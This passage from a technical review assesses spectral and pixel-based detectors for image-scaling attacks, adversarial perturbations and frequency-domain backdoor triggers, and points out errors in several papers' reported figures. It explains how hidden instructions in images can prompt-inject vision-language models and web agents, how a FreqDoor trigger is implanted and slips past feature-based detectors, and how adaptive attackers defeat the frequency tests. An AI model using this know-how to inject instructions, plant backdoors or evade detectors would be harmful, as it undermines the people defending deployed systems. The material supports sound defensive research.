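$$(u,v)=(c_m+k_1m',\;c_n+k_2n'),\qquad |k_1|\le\frac{m}{2m'},\quad |k_2|\le\frac{n}{2n'}$$

where (c_m, c_n) is the centre of the spectrum and k₁ and k₂ are whole numbers. The period of the grid is the scaling ratio, m/m′, so the distance between peaks is m′, the size of the output image.

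When a square image shrinks from 896 to 224 pixels on each side, the ratio is 4, and k₁ and k₂ run from −2 to 2. This puts peaks at −448, −224, 0, 224 and 448 bins from the centre in each direction. Bins −448 and 448 are the same because the spectrum repeats every 896 bins. That leaves 4×4 = 16 positions, or 15 without the centre. Twelve of the 15 form six mirror-image pairs, and the other three lie at the highest frequencies.

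In white noise, testing six independent points at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent requires a threshold of ln(6/0.01) ≈ 6.4 times the mean power, compared with 17.5 times for a blind search of the same image.

The peaks are not as sharp as those of a repeated tile, because the altered pixels differ from one another. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the alteration is a 224×224 difference picture (the hidden picture minus what the small image would otherwise have shown) with its pixels spread over the grid and zeros in between. Its spectrum is that of the difference picture, repeated every 224 bins in both directions, so each predicted position is the centre of a bright patch. The magnitude at the exact centre is the sum of all the differences, which can be small if the two pictures are equally bright on average, so a test should include the surrounding bins.

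A small hidden change is harder to detect than a whole hidden picture. If the hidden picture is on average 30 grey levels brighter than the original, the differences add up to 50,176 × 30, or about 1.5 million. In noise with a standard deviation of 5, the typical background magnitude is 5 × 896 = 4,480, so the peak is more than 300 times as high. For a black square of 15×15 pixels that is 100 levels darker than its surroundings, the differences add up to only 22,500, or five times the background, and the energy spreads over about 15 bins on either side of the peak.

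The scaling ratio is often not a whole number. Shrinking an image from 800 to 224 pixels gives a ratio of about 3.57, so the software moves sometimes three and sometimes four pixels between readings. This sequence of steps repeats every 25 pixels, which adds weaker peaks at multiples of 800/25 = 32 bins, while the main peaks stay at multiples of 224 bins. Bilinear and bicubic scaling require the attacker to alter more pixels, but the changes still follow the same grid.

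Peaks at the known positions can also have innocent causes, such as JPEG compression. In an image 896 pixels wide, JPEG's 8-pixel blocks produce peaks at multiples of 112 bins, which include all 15 positions in the example. A sampling grid with a period of 4 pixels does not produce peaks at odd multiples of 112, so if those peaks are as prominent as the others, compression is the likelier cause. An operator whose images are all the same size should set the threshold using clean images of that size, saved in the same format.

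### The tests

*Decamouflage* (Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2020) proposed three ways to detect scaling attacks. The first counts the bright points in the centred spectrum, wherever they are, and flags the image if there is more than one. The second shrinks the image, enlarges it and compares the result with the original. The third applies a minimum filter, which replaces each pixel with the darkest value in its neighbourhood, and measures how much the image changes. Kim and colleagues set their thresholds on one public image collection and tested them on another. They report 99.9 per cent accuracy when they knew the attack algorithm and 99.8 per cent when they did not, with an average running time below 174 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

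Quiring and colleagues replaced peak counting with two tests that use the predicted positions. Both start from the logarithm of the spectrum and leave out its centre.

The peak-spectrum test averages the values in square windows that extend 5 bins in each direction from the predicted positions. It then computes the percentage of values in the whole spectrum that are below this average. An attack raises that percentage.

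The peak-distance test divides the spectrum into one area for each predicted position, finds the highest point in each area, and averages the distances between these points and their predicted positions. In the 896-pixel example, the average would be about 86 bins if the highest point were equally likely to be anywhere in a 224×224 area, but an attack brings it close to zero.

Their other tests compare pixels. For the shrink-and-enlarge comparison, they measure similarity with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for 8-bit images is

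$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}255-10\log_{10}\mathrm{MSE}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A higher value means a closer match: 20 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 25.5 grey levels, and 40 decibels to 2.55. A clean photograph loses some detail when it shrinks and grows back, but an attacked one comes back as a different picture.

The clean-pixel filters use the scaling settings to find the pixels an attacker would have changed. They replace each of these pixels with the median of its neighbours, or with a randomly chosen neighbour, and compare the repaired image with the original. A comparison over the whole image would miss a small trigger, so two variants work on patches. The patch-clean filter shrinks both images and looks for a patch that matches much worse than average. The targeted version keeps the images at full size but compares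 only the pixels that the scaler reads.

### Results on ordinary attacks

Quiring and colleagues paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with unrelated target pictures. They attacked nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and nearest-neighbour scaling in Pillow, with varying scaling ratios and an output of 224×224 pixels. For each of the seven combinations, they kept 585 attack images that looked like the original before scaling and like the target afterwards. They added 585 clean photographs. They used half of each set to choose settings and fix thresholds at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and the other half for testing.

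In a second experiment, the attack blended the hidden picture into the shrunken image at only 30 per cent strength, making it a faint overlay. In a third, it added a black square of 225 pixels, less than half a per cent of the small image. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Whole image replaced | Faint overlay | Small trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0 | 99.7 | 81.0 |
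| Peak spectrum | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.8 |
| Clean-pixel filter (median) | 99.8 | 93.5 | 50.2 |
| Shrink and enlarge (PSNR) | 98.5 | 60 or less | 49.7 |
| Targeted patch-clean filter | 96.5 | 60 or less | 76.4 |
| Patch-clean filter | 50.0 | 60 or less | 75.7 |
| Peak counting, original threshold | 50.0 | 60 or less | 50.0 |
| Peak counting, threshold set on the data | 76.7 | 60 or less | 49.6 |

The two tests that use known positions raised no false alarms on the whole-image attacks, but with about 290 clean test images, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 1 per cent.

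Peak counting did no better than guessing, with an accuracy of 50 per cent on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to natural peaks in clean photographs, such as those from a car's radiator grille, but natural peaks would cause false alarms, and their results list none for the original method. At that accuracy, having no false alarms means that the method flagged no images at all. Even with a threshold set on the data, it detected only about 55 per cent of the whole-image attacks, which supports using known positions whether or not natural peaks explain the original failure.

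The two studies also disagree about how to compare pixels. Kim and colleagues preferred the mean squared error to PSNR, but Quiring and colleagues found that both measures gave identical accuracy, as the formula for PSNR suggests. They suspect that an integer overflow distorted the earlier result.

The accuracies for small triggers are higher than the detection rates because half the test images are clean, so a test that flags nothing scores 50 per cent. For the peak-spectrum test, an accuracy of 89.8 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1.1 per cent imply a detection rate of about 81 per cent. The same calculation gives 63 per cent for peak distance and 53 to 54 per cent for the patch filters. The study's introduction gives detection rates of 90 per cent for the frequency tests and at least three in four for the pixel comparisons, but these figures match the accuracies and overstate the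 share of attacks the tests caught.

The trigger's content also affects detection accuracy. The peak-spectrum test reached 93 per cent accuracy on a black circle of 305 pixels but only 79 per cent on a rainbow-coloured square. In the rainbow square, lighter and darker colours partly cancel in the sum that sets the height of the peak. The trigger's position did not affect where the peaks appeared. Thresholds chosen with one trigger worked equally well on the others.

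The best test for a small trigger also depends on the scaling algorithm. Bicubic scaling forces the attacker to change more pixels than nearest-neighbour scaling does. In TensorFlow, this raised the accuracy of the peak-spectrum test from 85 to 94 per cent but lowered that of the targeted patch-clean filter from 86 to 62 per cent, because the filter had more pixels to repair.

### Compression and adaptive attackers

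JPEG compression weakens high frequencies, where many of the predicted peaks lie. Quiring and colleagues compressed the attack images and measured the accuracy of the peak-spectrum test and how often the attack still worked. In their experiments with altered attack images, the test's lowest accuracy for whole-image attacks is 33.4 per cent. A test that flags nothing would have exactly that accuracy on 585 attack images and 293 clean ones. The lowest accuracy for small triggers is 33.0 per cent, which is consistent with missing every attack and raising a few false alarms. These results therefore seem to include two attack images for every clean one, and the table assumes that ratio to convert the accuracies for small triggers into approximate detection rates.

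| JPEG quality | Whole image: accuracy | Whole image: attack still works | Trigger: accuracy | Trigger: approximate detection rate | Trigger: attack still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 99.8% | 85% | 84.8% | 78% | 77% |
| 70 | 99.4% | 47% | 77.4% | 67% | 75% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 24% | 70.9% | 57% | 74% |

Compression stops most whole-image attacks from working long before it makes them undetectable. Small triggers are a greater concern because they keep working under compression while becoming harder to detect. Compression reduces the accuracy of peak distance more than that of peak spectrum. On triggers, peak distance is 72 per cent accurate at quality 90 and 58 per cent accurate at quality 50.

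An adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and shapes the image to pass it, can defeat both frequency tests. The attacker can calculate the positions that help the defender as easily as the defender can. For whole-image attacks, one form of adaptation cut the accuracy of the peak-spectrum test from 99.9 to 63 per cent while the attack still worked on 84 per cent of images. However, the images lost brightness and contrast, and the shrunken result became a mixture of the two pictures. Adaptation had almost no drawback with small triggers, which worked about 77 per cent of the time however strongly the attacker adapted the image. The peak-distance test was also easy to defeat, and whole-image attacks still succeeded 98 to 99 per cent of the time at levels of adaptation where it failed.

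Pixel comparisons are harder to evade. If shrinking the image reveals a different picture, enlarging the result cannot restore the original, so the comparison will show a difference. To get past a clean-pixel filter, the attacker must also alter the neighbouring pixels, which makes the change visible. Quiring and colleagues rely on this reasoning and on the 2020 work, and they report no new adaptive experiment against the pixel comparisons. The reasoning is strongest for attacks that replace the whole picture, since a faint overlay already defeated the PSNR comparison without being adapted to evade it. An attacker might also evade the patch filters by spreading a trigger over several patches.

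Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend combining both kinds of test. For whole-image attacks, a majority vote of four tests made no errors. For small triggers, flagging an image if either the peak-spectrum test or the targeted patch-clean filter flagged it gave a detection rate of 86 per cent with 2 per cent false positives. The peak-spectrum test alone had nearly the same accuracy (91.8 per cent against 92.0) at a similar false-positive rate. Requiring a majority of three tests removed all false positives but lowered the detection rate to 70 per cent. Combining tests helps mainly because an attacker has to pass different kinds of test at once, but Quiring and colleagues did not measure how much harder that is.

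### Variable input sizes and unknown resizers

The 2023 experiments used a classifier with one fixed input size. The method should also work for vision-language models, because the attack depends only on the resizing step, but the operator has to reproduce that step exactly.

Padding can change the spacing of the peaks. LLaVA-1.5 pads an image to a square before shrinking it to 336×336 pixels. A 1200×900 photograph becomes 1200×1200, then shrinks by a factor of 3.57 in both directions. In the original file, the peaks are 336 bins apart horizontally but only 900/3.57 = 252 bins apart vertically. A test that checks for a spacing of 336 in both directions would miss most of them.

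Large input limits change the problem more because images shrink less. In Anthropic's example, an image of 3840×2160 pixels shrinks to 2576×1449, a ratio of only 1.49. Quiring and colleagues' formula then gives no position except the centre, because the first peak would be 2576 bins away and the horizontal spectrum extends only 1920 bins from the centre. Aliasing moves that peak to 3840 − 2576 = 1264 bins from the centre, so the test should include that position. The attack is also harder to hide at this ratio, because even nearest-neighbour scaling uses 45 per cent of the pixels.

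If a model can resize an image in several ways, the operator can test each plausible output size, but each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1 per cent across 20 sizes, each test can have a rate of only 0.05 per cent. That is an average of one false alarm in 2,000 clean images, so the few hundred that Quiring and colleagues used would be too few to set the threshold.

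An operator who doesn't know the resizer can also start with a blind search for peaks. The distance between peaks equals the output size the attacker targeted, so peaks 224 or 336 bins apart are a reason to shrink the image to that size and look at it. They don't prove an attack, because an ordinary JPEG 1792 pixels wide also has block peaks 224 bins apart.

Comparing pixels requires knowing the scaling algorithm and its implementation as well as the target size. Trail of Bits found that Pillow, PyTorch, OpenCV and TensorFlow use different smoothing and alignment in algorithms of the same name. The company identified the resizers in deployed products by submitting test images with checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and examining the distortions. An operator can use the same approach to find out what a supplier's system does to images.

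### Hidden text without a sampling grid

Some images change their apparent content when they shrink but probably contain no sampling grid. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, made such images with an image generator. The generator receives a scene description, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, and a black-and-white picture of a short instruction, whose words influence the light and dark areas of the scene. An image counts as a success if a model does not report the text at 512×512 pixels but does after the image shrinks to 64×64. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people cannot see the words.

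Their defence experiments suggest that the text doesn't depend on particular pixels. Area scaling defeats the sampling attack, but here it only lowered the success rate from 68 to 67 per cent. Median filtering and smoothing had equally little effect. Zhao and colleagues show no spectra, so the absence of a grid is an inference, but it is consistent with the sampling limit. An image 64 pixels wide can hold at most 32 cycles across, so text that survives careful shrinking to that size must lie within 32 bins of the centre of the original spectrum in each direction, where the photograph is strongest. A search for isolated peaks is unlikely to find the text, and any peaks it does find may come from the fabric.

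The attack is a threat only when images are shrunk severely. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 59 per cent for images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, 18 per cent at 128×128 and less than 6 per cent at 336×336. Zhao and colleagues also placed the images on web pages used by two AI agents. The agents reported the hidden text much more often than they did with the comparison images, but they took an action that served the attacker only about 4 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent with the comparison images.

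Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model reads in a 512-pixel version of an image with the text it reads in nine smaller versions. These are made by shrinking the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels with area, bicubic and Lanczos scaling (Lanczos is another weighted average of neighbouring pixels). ScaleGuard rejects the image if text that is absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. Zhao and colleagues used 30 attack images and 30 matched clean ones to choose the thresholds for how many small versions must agree and how similar their texts must be.

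ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images whose scenes were not used in calibration, and successful attacks fell from 43 to 17. It rejected none of 70 matched clean images, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of several per cent. The hidden instructions were the same ten as in the calibration set, so the experiment did not test new text.

Zhao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the detector and retrained the generator once on images that had passed it. On 40 attack images with unseen scenes, the rejection rate fell to 27.5 per cent. The new images were also less effective without the defence, with 17 successes. ScaleGuard stopped 11 of these, or 65 per cent, compared with 60 per cent before the retraining. A single round of retraining is a mild test, however. Under a stricter measure of success, only seven attacks succeeded without the defence, and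 three of those still succeeded with it.

ScaleGuard requires a model to read ten versions of every image, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long this takes. Its fixed set of small versions could also miss an ordinary sampling attack. Area scaling suppresses the hidden picture, and the other small versions may not show it if the attack was designed for a different algorithm or output size. Adding a version made with the system's own resizer, at the model's input size, would cover that case.

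## Detecting adversarial perturbations from their spectrum

An image-scaling attack leaves a grid because the resizer reads pixels at fixed intervals. Adversarial perturbations need not repeat, but some universal ones do, and a search for peaks in the spectrum can find them. A perturbation computed for a single image usually has no period, so detectors for it measure how the image's energy is spread across frequencies instead of looking for peaks.

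### Perturbations that repeat

The simplest periodic perturbation is a single wave. In 2019 Tsuzuku and Sato showed that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, are sensitive to single Fourier waves, and they used this weakness to build a universal perturbation. *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata* (Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues, 2020) reports that this perturbation has a fooling rate (the share of images on which the model's answer changes) of 40 to 53 per cent for three classifiers.

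A blind search finds such a wave easily. In a 224×224 image with noise of standard deviation 5 grey levels, a wave with an amplitude of 10 grey levels, a common limit for universal perturbations, produces a spectral peak about 50,000 times the mean noise power. The threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is only 14.7 times the mean noise power.

Gabor noise, a pattern from computer graphics that Co and colleagues used as a universal perturbation, is less regular. It consists of many small patches of a wave at random positions, each fading out from its centre like a bell curve. Because the patches don't line up, the peak widens into a spot. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and all the patches share one direction, the spot in a 224-pixel image has a standard deviation of about 3.6 bins. With the same background noise and total pattern energy as before, the spot's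 centre still has about 1,200 times the background power. But the spot also raises the average of the surrounding bins, so a test that divides each bin's power by the average of a small neighbourhood will underestimate how far the peak rises above the background.

Turing patterns are the stripes and spots that Alan Turing's 1952 theory of animal markings predicts. Tursynbek and colleagues generate them with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same update rule. Each cell n(i, j) starts at +1 or −1, and at every step

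$$n_{k+1}(i,j)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{m,l}Y(m,l)\,n_k(i+m,\,j+l)\Big)$$

In the classic version, the kernel Y gives nearby cells positive weights and cells a little further away negative ones, with all weights adding up to zero. The weighted sum amplifies one wavelength more than others, so after many steps the pattern has a typical stripe width.

Tursynbek and colleagues also explain why some universal perturbations look like these patterns. One method computes such a perturbation by repeatedly multiplying it by a matrix derived from the network's gradients and taking the sign of each pixel. Under some assumptions about which units are active, the matrix averaged over many images acts approximately like a single kernel, so the method follows nearly the same rule as the automaton. When they applied the method to the first 15 layers of the classifier VGG-19, deeper layers gave coarser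 patterns, as the theory predicts.

Turing patterns limited to 10 grey levels, with random settings, fooled three classifiers on 45 to 53 per cent of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. An attacker who used the model's answers to adjust the kernel raised the fooling rate to about 95 per cent for MobileNetV2 and 78 per cent for VGG-19, but only to 53 per cent for InceptionV3.

Some of the adjusted patterns were essentially single waves. Deleting every frequency weaker than 90 per cent of the strongest left the fooling rate for VGG-19 at about 78 per cent. The same deletion visibly changed one pattern for InceptionV3 and lowered its fooling rate from 53 to 51 per cent, so the automaton can also produce patterns that a single wave can't reproduce.

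A Turing pattern from a circular kernel has a fixed stripe width but no fixed direction, so its energy forms a ring around the centre of the spectrum. A tester can look for the ring by averaging the power at each distance from the centre, even if no single point on the ring stands out. For stripes that repeat every 8 pixels in a 224-pixel image, the ring has a radius of 28 bins and passes through about 176 bins, of which 88 are independent and the rest are their mirror images. In clean noise, the average power of 88 independent bins varies by about 11 per cent, so a 50 per cent increase at one radius would be clear.

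### Triggers made in the frequency domain

A backdoor trigger can also change the spectrum directly. In September 2026 Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, described such a trigger for vision-language models. The attacker takes the Fourier transform of a clean image and of a second image, the trigger source. At selected frequencies, the clean magnitude A_c is replaced with a mixture

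$$\tilde A=(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s$$

where A_s is the source's magnitude and α sets the strength of the trigger. The phases stay those of the clean image, so edges and objects remain in place. The inverse transform then gives a picture that looks almost the same as the original.

Prodhan and colleagues implanted the backdoor by fine-tuning three models on a mixture of 60 per cent clean and 40 per cent triggered examples. They trained only the projector, the component that passes image features to the language model. When the models captioned images from Flickr8k, a photograph collection, the trigger worked on 98 to nearly 100 per cent of them. On the more varied COCO collection, it worked on 89 per cent of images for BLIP-2, 84 per cent for InstructBLIP and 55 per cent for LLaVA.

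Perturbing an image in the frequency domain does not by itself produce a peak. If the source is an ordinary photograph, the mixture's magnitudes are as irregular as the clean image's. Even a source with strong peaks may leave only weak ones in the mixture. For example, if α = 0.1 and the clean image has the background magnitude at some frequency, the mixture must reach 3.8 times that magnitude to pass the power threshold of 14.7. The source's magnitude at that frequency must then be about 29 times the background.

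Prodhan and colleagues ran three backdoor detectors, none of which examines the image's Fourier spectrum. Spectral Signatures, despite its name, looks for outliers among the model's internal features. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it flagged 4 to 12 per cent of triggered images. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between the model's activations, flagged 58 per cent on BLIP-2 but 5 per cent on LLaVA, which is no better than chance. The trigger can therefore evade tests on the model's features, but these results don't show whether a test on the pixels would find it.

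### Why noise computed for one image has no grid

Most attacks on a single image follow the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change to increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, L the model's error and ε the maximum change per pixel. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and keeps each pixel's total change within ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.

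The gradient depends on the picture as well as the network. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this by averaging the perturbations that 270 networks produced for ten noisy copies of the same image. The random parts largely cancelled, and the outlines of the depicted object appeared. Twelve people who saw only these averages chose the right label from 20 options about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. There is no reason to expect a perturbation that follows an object's outlines to repeat every 8 pixels.

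Even a strong perturbation produces no spectral peaks if it changes neighbouring pixels almost independently. It raises the spectrum by about the same factor at all frequencies, and a blind search removes that factor when it divides the spectrum by its local average.

The network's structure can still leave a faint grid. Many networks have strided layers, whose filters move several pixels at a time. With a stride of 2 and a filter 7 pixels wide, the pixels in a row alternate between feeding into three filter positions and four, and the gradient passes back through the same connections. Menn and colleagues added 1,000 samples of random noise to an image, computed a perturbation for each copy with the classifier ResNet50, and summed the results. Weak checkerboards appeared, and with much stronger noise they became clearer and their periods changed. Menn and colleagues suggest a link to known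 checkerboard artefacts in neural networks but did not test the cause. Stronger noise may make the checkerboards clearer because it hides the picture, so that what the gradients share comes mainly from the network's regular structure.

A tester normally has one suspect image, not a thousand perturbations for it, so the checkerboards are more useful as evidence about the network than for detection.

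### Universal perturbations and hidden pictures

A universal perturbation can't follow the outlines of one picture because it has to work on thousands. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared making such a perturbation with hiding a secret picture in an arbitrary photograph. In both cases, a program must respond to a faint pattern despite a much stronger image. They attribute this response to the pattern's high spatial frequencies, where photographs have little energy and networks are sensitive.

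Their first piece of evidence comes from a failed attempt to hide one picture inside another. They divided the secret picture's pixel values by ten, added the result to a photograph and trained a network to recover the secret. The network could recover it from the scaled values alone, but not after they were added to the photograph, because the two pictures occupied the same low frequencies. A trained encoder instead turned the secret into a fine, high-frequency pattern, from which the decoder recovered the secret with an average error of 3.5 grey levels. The error rose to 98 when the covering image was random noise, which has as much energy at high frequencies as at low ones.

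They also combined the low spatial frequencies of one photograph with the high spatial frequencies of another. People mostly see the low-frequency photograph in these hybrids. VGG-19 assigned the label of the high-frequency photograph to 20 per cent of hybrids and the label of the low-frequency photograph to 0.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these and other tests that universal perturbations which work on most images are strictly a high-frequency phenomenon. This claim is weaker than it sounds because they set the cut-offs for high frequency low. In the hybrid test, "fine" included every wave more than 10 bins from the centre horizontally or vertically, or a period shorter than about 22 pixels in a 224-pixel image. In another test, they removed all waves within 30 bins of the centre from a universal perturbation, and its fooling rate for VGG-19 fell only from 94 to 90 per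 cent. The remaining waves had periods of up to 7.5 pixels, far above the 2-pixel minimum. The results show that universal perturbations don't need the coarsest waves, but not that their energy lies at the highest frequencies.

They quantify high-frequency content by the entropy of the Fourier image, which increases as energy spreads over more of the spectrum. A single very fine wave would therefore score low, even though all its energy is at a high frequency.

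The same pattern can also be both an adversarial perturbation and a watermark. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder to hide a picture in its output. That output fooled five classifiers on 85 to 96 per cent of images, and a decoder recovered the hidden picture from it with an average error of 9 to 14 grey levels. Finding a fine pattern in an image therefore does not reveal whether it is meant to deceive a model, carry a message or both.

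### Cosine coefficients of a learned residual

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) describes an early detector for universal perturbations. Like a blind search, it starts with a residual. A small network in front of the classifier learns to change perturbed images so that the classifier gives the answer it would have given for the clean version. The detector subtracts this network's output from its input to get the residual, converts the residual to grey and computes its discrete cosine transform. It then passes the logarithms of the coefficients' absolute values to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of examples. If the support vector machine detects a perturbation, the system uses the corrected image. Otherwise it uses the original.

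The learned network is less likely than a general denoiser to keep a repeating pattern as part of the picture, because it is trained to remove whatever changes the classifier's output.

Akhtar and colleagues computed 50 universal perturbations for each of three classifiers. They limited half to 10 grey levels per pixel and the other half to a total size equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 5 levels. They then tested the detector on 10,000 new images, about half of them altered with perturbations not used in its training. Its accuracy was between 92.5 and 98.6 per cent. When they trained it on one kind of perturbation and tested it on the other, accuracy stayed above 92 per cent in most cases but fell to 84 per cent for one classifier and 81 per cent for another.

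Akhtar and colleagues call these figures detection rates, but they are the share of correct decisions on clean and perturbed images together. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 95 per cent could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. The system also relies partly on secrecy, because an attacker who had the correcting network could compute a perturbation against it and the classifier together. Akhtar and colleagues reply that stronger perturbations are easier to detect, but this would not help against an attacker who also had the detector and optimised the perturbation against it.

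### Fourier magnitudes of images and feature maps

SpectralDefense, a 2021 detector by Harder and colleagues, omits the residual step. Its simpler version computes the Fourier transform of each colour channel and passes all the magnitudes to logistic regression, which multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. A 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 magnitudes. This version needs no access to the model under attack.

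The second version also examines the model's feature maps, the arrays of numbers that its internal layers produce. It applies the Fourier transform to maps from several layers and uses either the magnitudes or the phases of the results. The table gives the detection accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 images, half of them attacked, with the classifier VGG-16 as the target.

| Attack | Image magnitudes | Feature-map magnitudes | Feature-map phases |
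|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.1 | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| BIM | 93.5 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
| PGD | 93.6 | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| DeepFool | 58.0 | 72.0 | 86.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 54.7 | 69.9 | 86.8 |

The magnitudes of the image's spectrum work well for detecting the three attacks with a fixed budget of about 8 grey levels, but are barely better than guessing on the two that minimise the change. The image's phases gave 50 to 53 per cent on all five attacks. Feature maps help because a perturbation tiny in the pixels must eventually change the model's answer, so its effect grows in the later layers. Magnitudes from the last few layers alone separated DeepFool images from clean ones far better than those from the early layers did.

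Harder and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack, which isn't possible when the attack is unknown. They therefore also tested detectors on attacks they hadn't been trained on, measuring the AUC, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Detectors using image magnitudes transferred well among FGSM, BIM and PGD, with AUCs above 97 per cent. When trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on DeepFool, the detector using feature-map magnitudes had an AUC of 33 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, while the one using feature-map phases had an AUC of 91 per cent. They did not test the detectors against an adaptive attacker.

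Harder and colleagues also tested which frequencies are useful for detection. For BIM, using only bins 0 to 8 gave an AUC of 54 per cent and bins 24 to 32 gave 59 per cent, but bins 8 to 16 and 16 to 24 each gave about 98 per cent. They conclude that the signal lies in the middle frequencies, but they have probably misread the numbering. In a 32-pixel image the highest frequency is at bin 16, and the bins above it mirror those below. If the bands follow the numbering in their formula, bins 8 to 24 contain the highest frequencies, and bins 0 to 8 and 24 to 32 contain the lowest. The similar results for mirrored bands fit this reading.

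Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, applied the method to AutoAttack, a set of four attacks used as a standard test of robustness. They kept only the magnitudes and added larger photographs from ImageNet. For the version that uses only the image, their abstract reports a detection accuracy of 99.3 per cent on ImageNet at a maximum change of 8 grey levels, but this figure is the share of attacked images the detector caught. In the same experiment, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 87.1 per cent. If the test set contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector flagged about 29 per cent of the clean ones, and its overall accuracy was about 85 per cent.

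The same calculation for smaller perturbations gives the following approximate rates on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Maximum change (grey levels) | Image only: detection rate | Image only: false positives | Feature maps: detection rate | Feature maps: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99 | 29 | 99 | 5 |
| 4 | 91 | 45 | 97 | 10 |
| 2 | 72 | 67 | 83 | 19 |
| 1 | 56 | 55 | 69 | 35 |

AutoAttack changed the classifier's answer on nearly every image at all four perturbation sizes. When the perturbation was 2 grey levels, the image-only detector flagged clean images almost as often as attacked ones, so an attacker could evade it by using a smaller perturbation, without knowing anything about the detector.

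On CIFAR-10 the image-only detector did much better, missing no attacks and giving about 4 per cent false positives at 8 grey levels. One reason may be that CIFAR-10 images give the detector fewer inputs. A 224×224 colour image has about 150,000 magnitudes, and Lorenz and colleagues trained on only about 1,000 attacked images, so the detector could easily learn accidental differences. Another may be that how much a perturbation stands out depends on the photograph's size and subject.

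These results are dated in that they concern convolutional classifiers, mostly with small inputs, and none of the experiments involved a model that answers in text.

### One ratio of gradient energy to pixel energy

A detector from July 2026 needs no training on attacks. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, converts an image to grey and measures how much brightness changes from pixel to pixel. This is the image gradient, which has nothing to do with the model's gradient. The score is

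$$T=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k^2}{\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}^2}$$

Each g_k is a change in brightness across or down the image, each w_k is a positive weight, and the x_ij are the pixel values. The numerator is the gradient energy and the denominator is the pixel energy. The formulas for the changes and their weights are called "mimetic" because they imitate properties of exact derivatives on a grid. The tester computes T for a set of clean images and chooses a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate.

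The score is a spectral measurement even though it uses no Fourier transform. The gradient of a wave of frequency f cycles per pixel has (2πf)² times the energy of the wave, so T is approximately the energy-weighted average of (2πf)² over the spectrum. Fine noise raises this average because it adds energy at high frequencies.

The evidence comes from one photograph and one network. Corbino attacked a standard test picture of peppers, at 227×227 pixels, targeting the small classifier SqueezeNet and changing pixel values by at most 16 grey levels. FGSM raised T to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, depending on how accurately the chosen formula approximates the derivative. PGD, the stronger attack, raised it to only 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth perturbation of equal amplitude, with two cycles across the image in each direction, left T within 1 per cent of its clean value.

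One picture is not enough to set a threshold or estimate its false-positive rate, because T varies between clean photographs. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, T is about 0.024 when neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.97, which is close to the value for the clean peppers. T rises to about 0.048 at a correlation of 0.94 and 0.096 at 0.88, roughly the values for the peppers after PGD and FGSM respectively. A clean photograph of a fine texture, such as grass or gravel, could therefore have as high a T as an attacked photograph of peppers.

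The perturbation was also twice as strong as in the AutoAttack tests, which used 8 grey levels. Halving its amplitude would reduce the added gradient energy to a quarter, if the pattern kept its shape. The ratio would then fall from 4.1 to about 1.8 for FGSM and from 1.9 to about 1.2 for PGD. Corbino acknowledges that an attacker who also minimises T could bring it close to its value for a clean image, though the attack would then succeed less often or change the pixels more.

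### How far adversarial noise is high-frequency

The gradient ratio and the detectors that learn from Fourier magnitudes both depend on adversarial noise having a consistent spectrum. The gradient ratio works only if the noise is finer than the detail in the picture. The learned detectors can use any frequency, but only if new attacks use the same frequencies as the attacks in training.

In 2019 Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are not strictly high-frequency. Zhang and colleagues accept this for perturbations made for a single image and limit their own claim to universal ones. They also cite two studies of deliberately low-frequency attacks. Maiya and colleagues found that the frequencies depend on the data set and the attack. Tursynbek and colleagues obtained coarser universal perturbations from deeper layers, which suggests that an attacker has some choice of scale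 even when the perturbation is universal.

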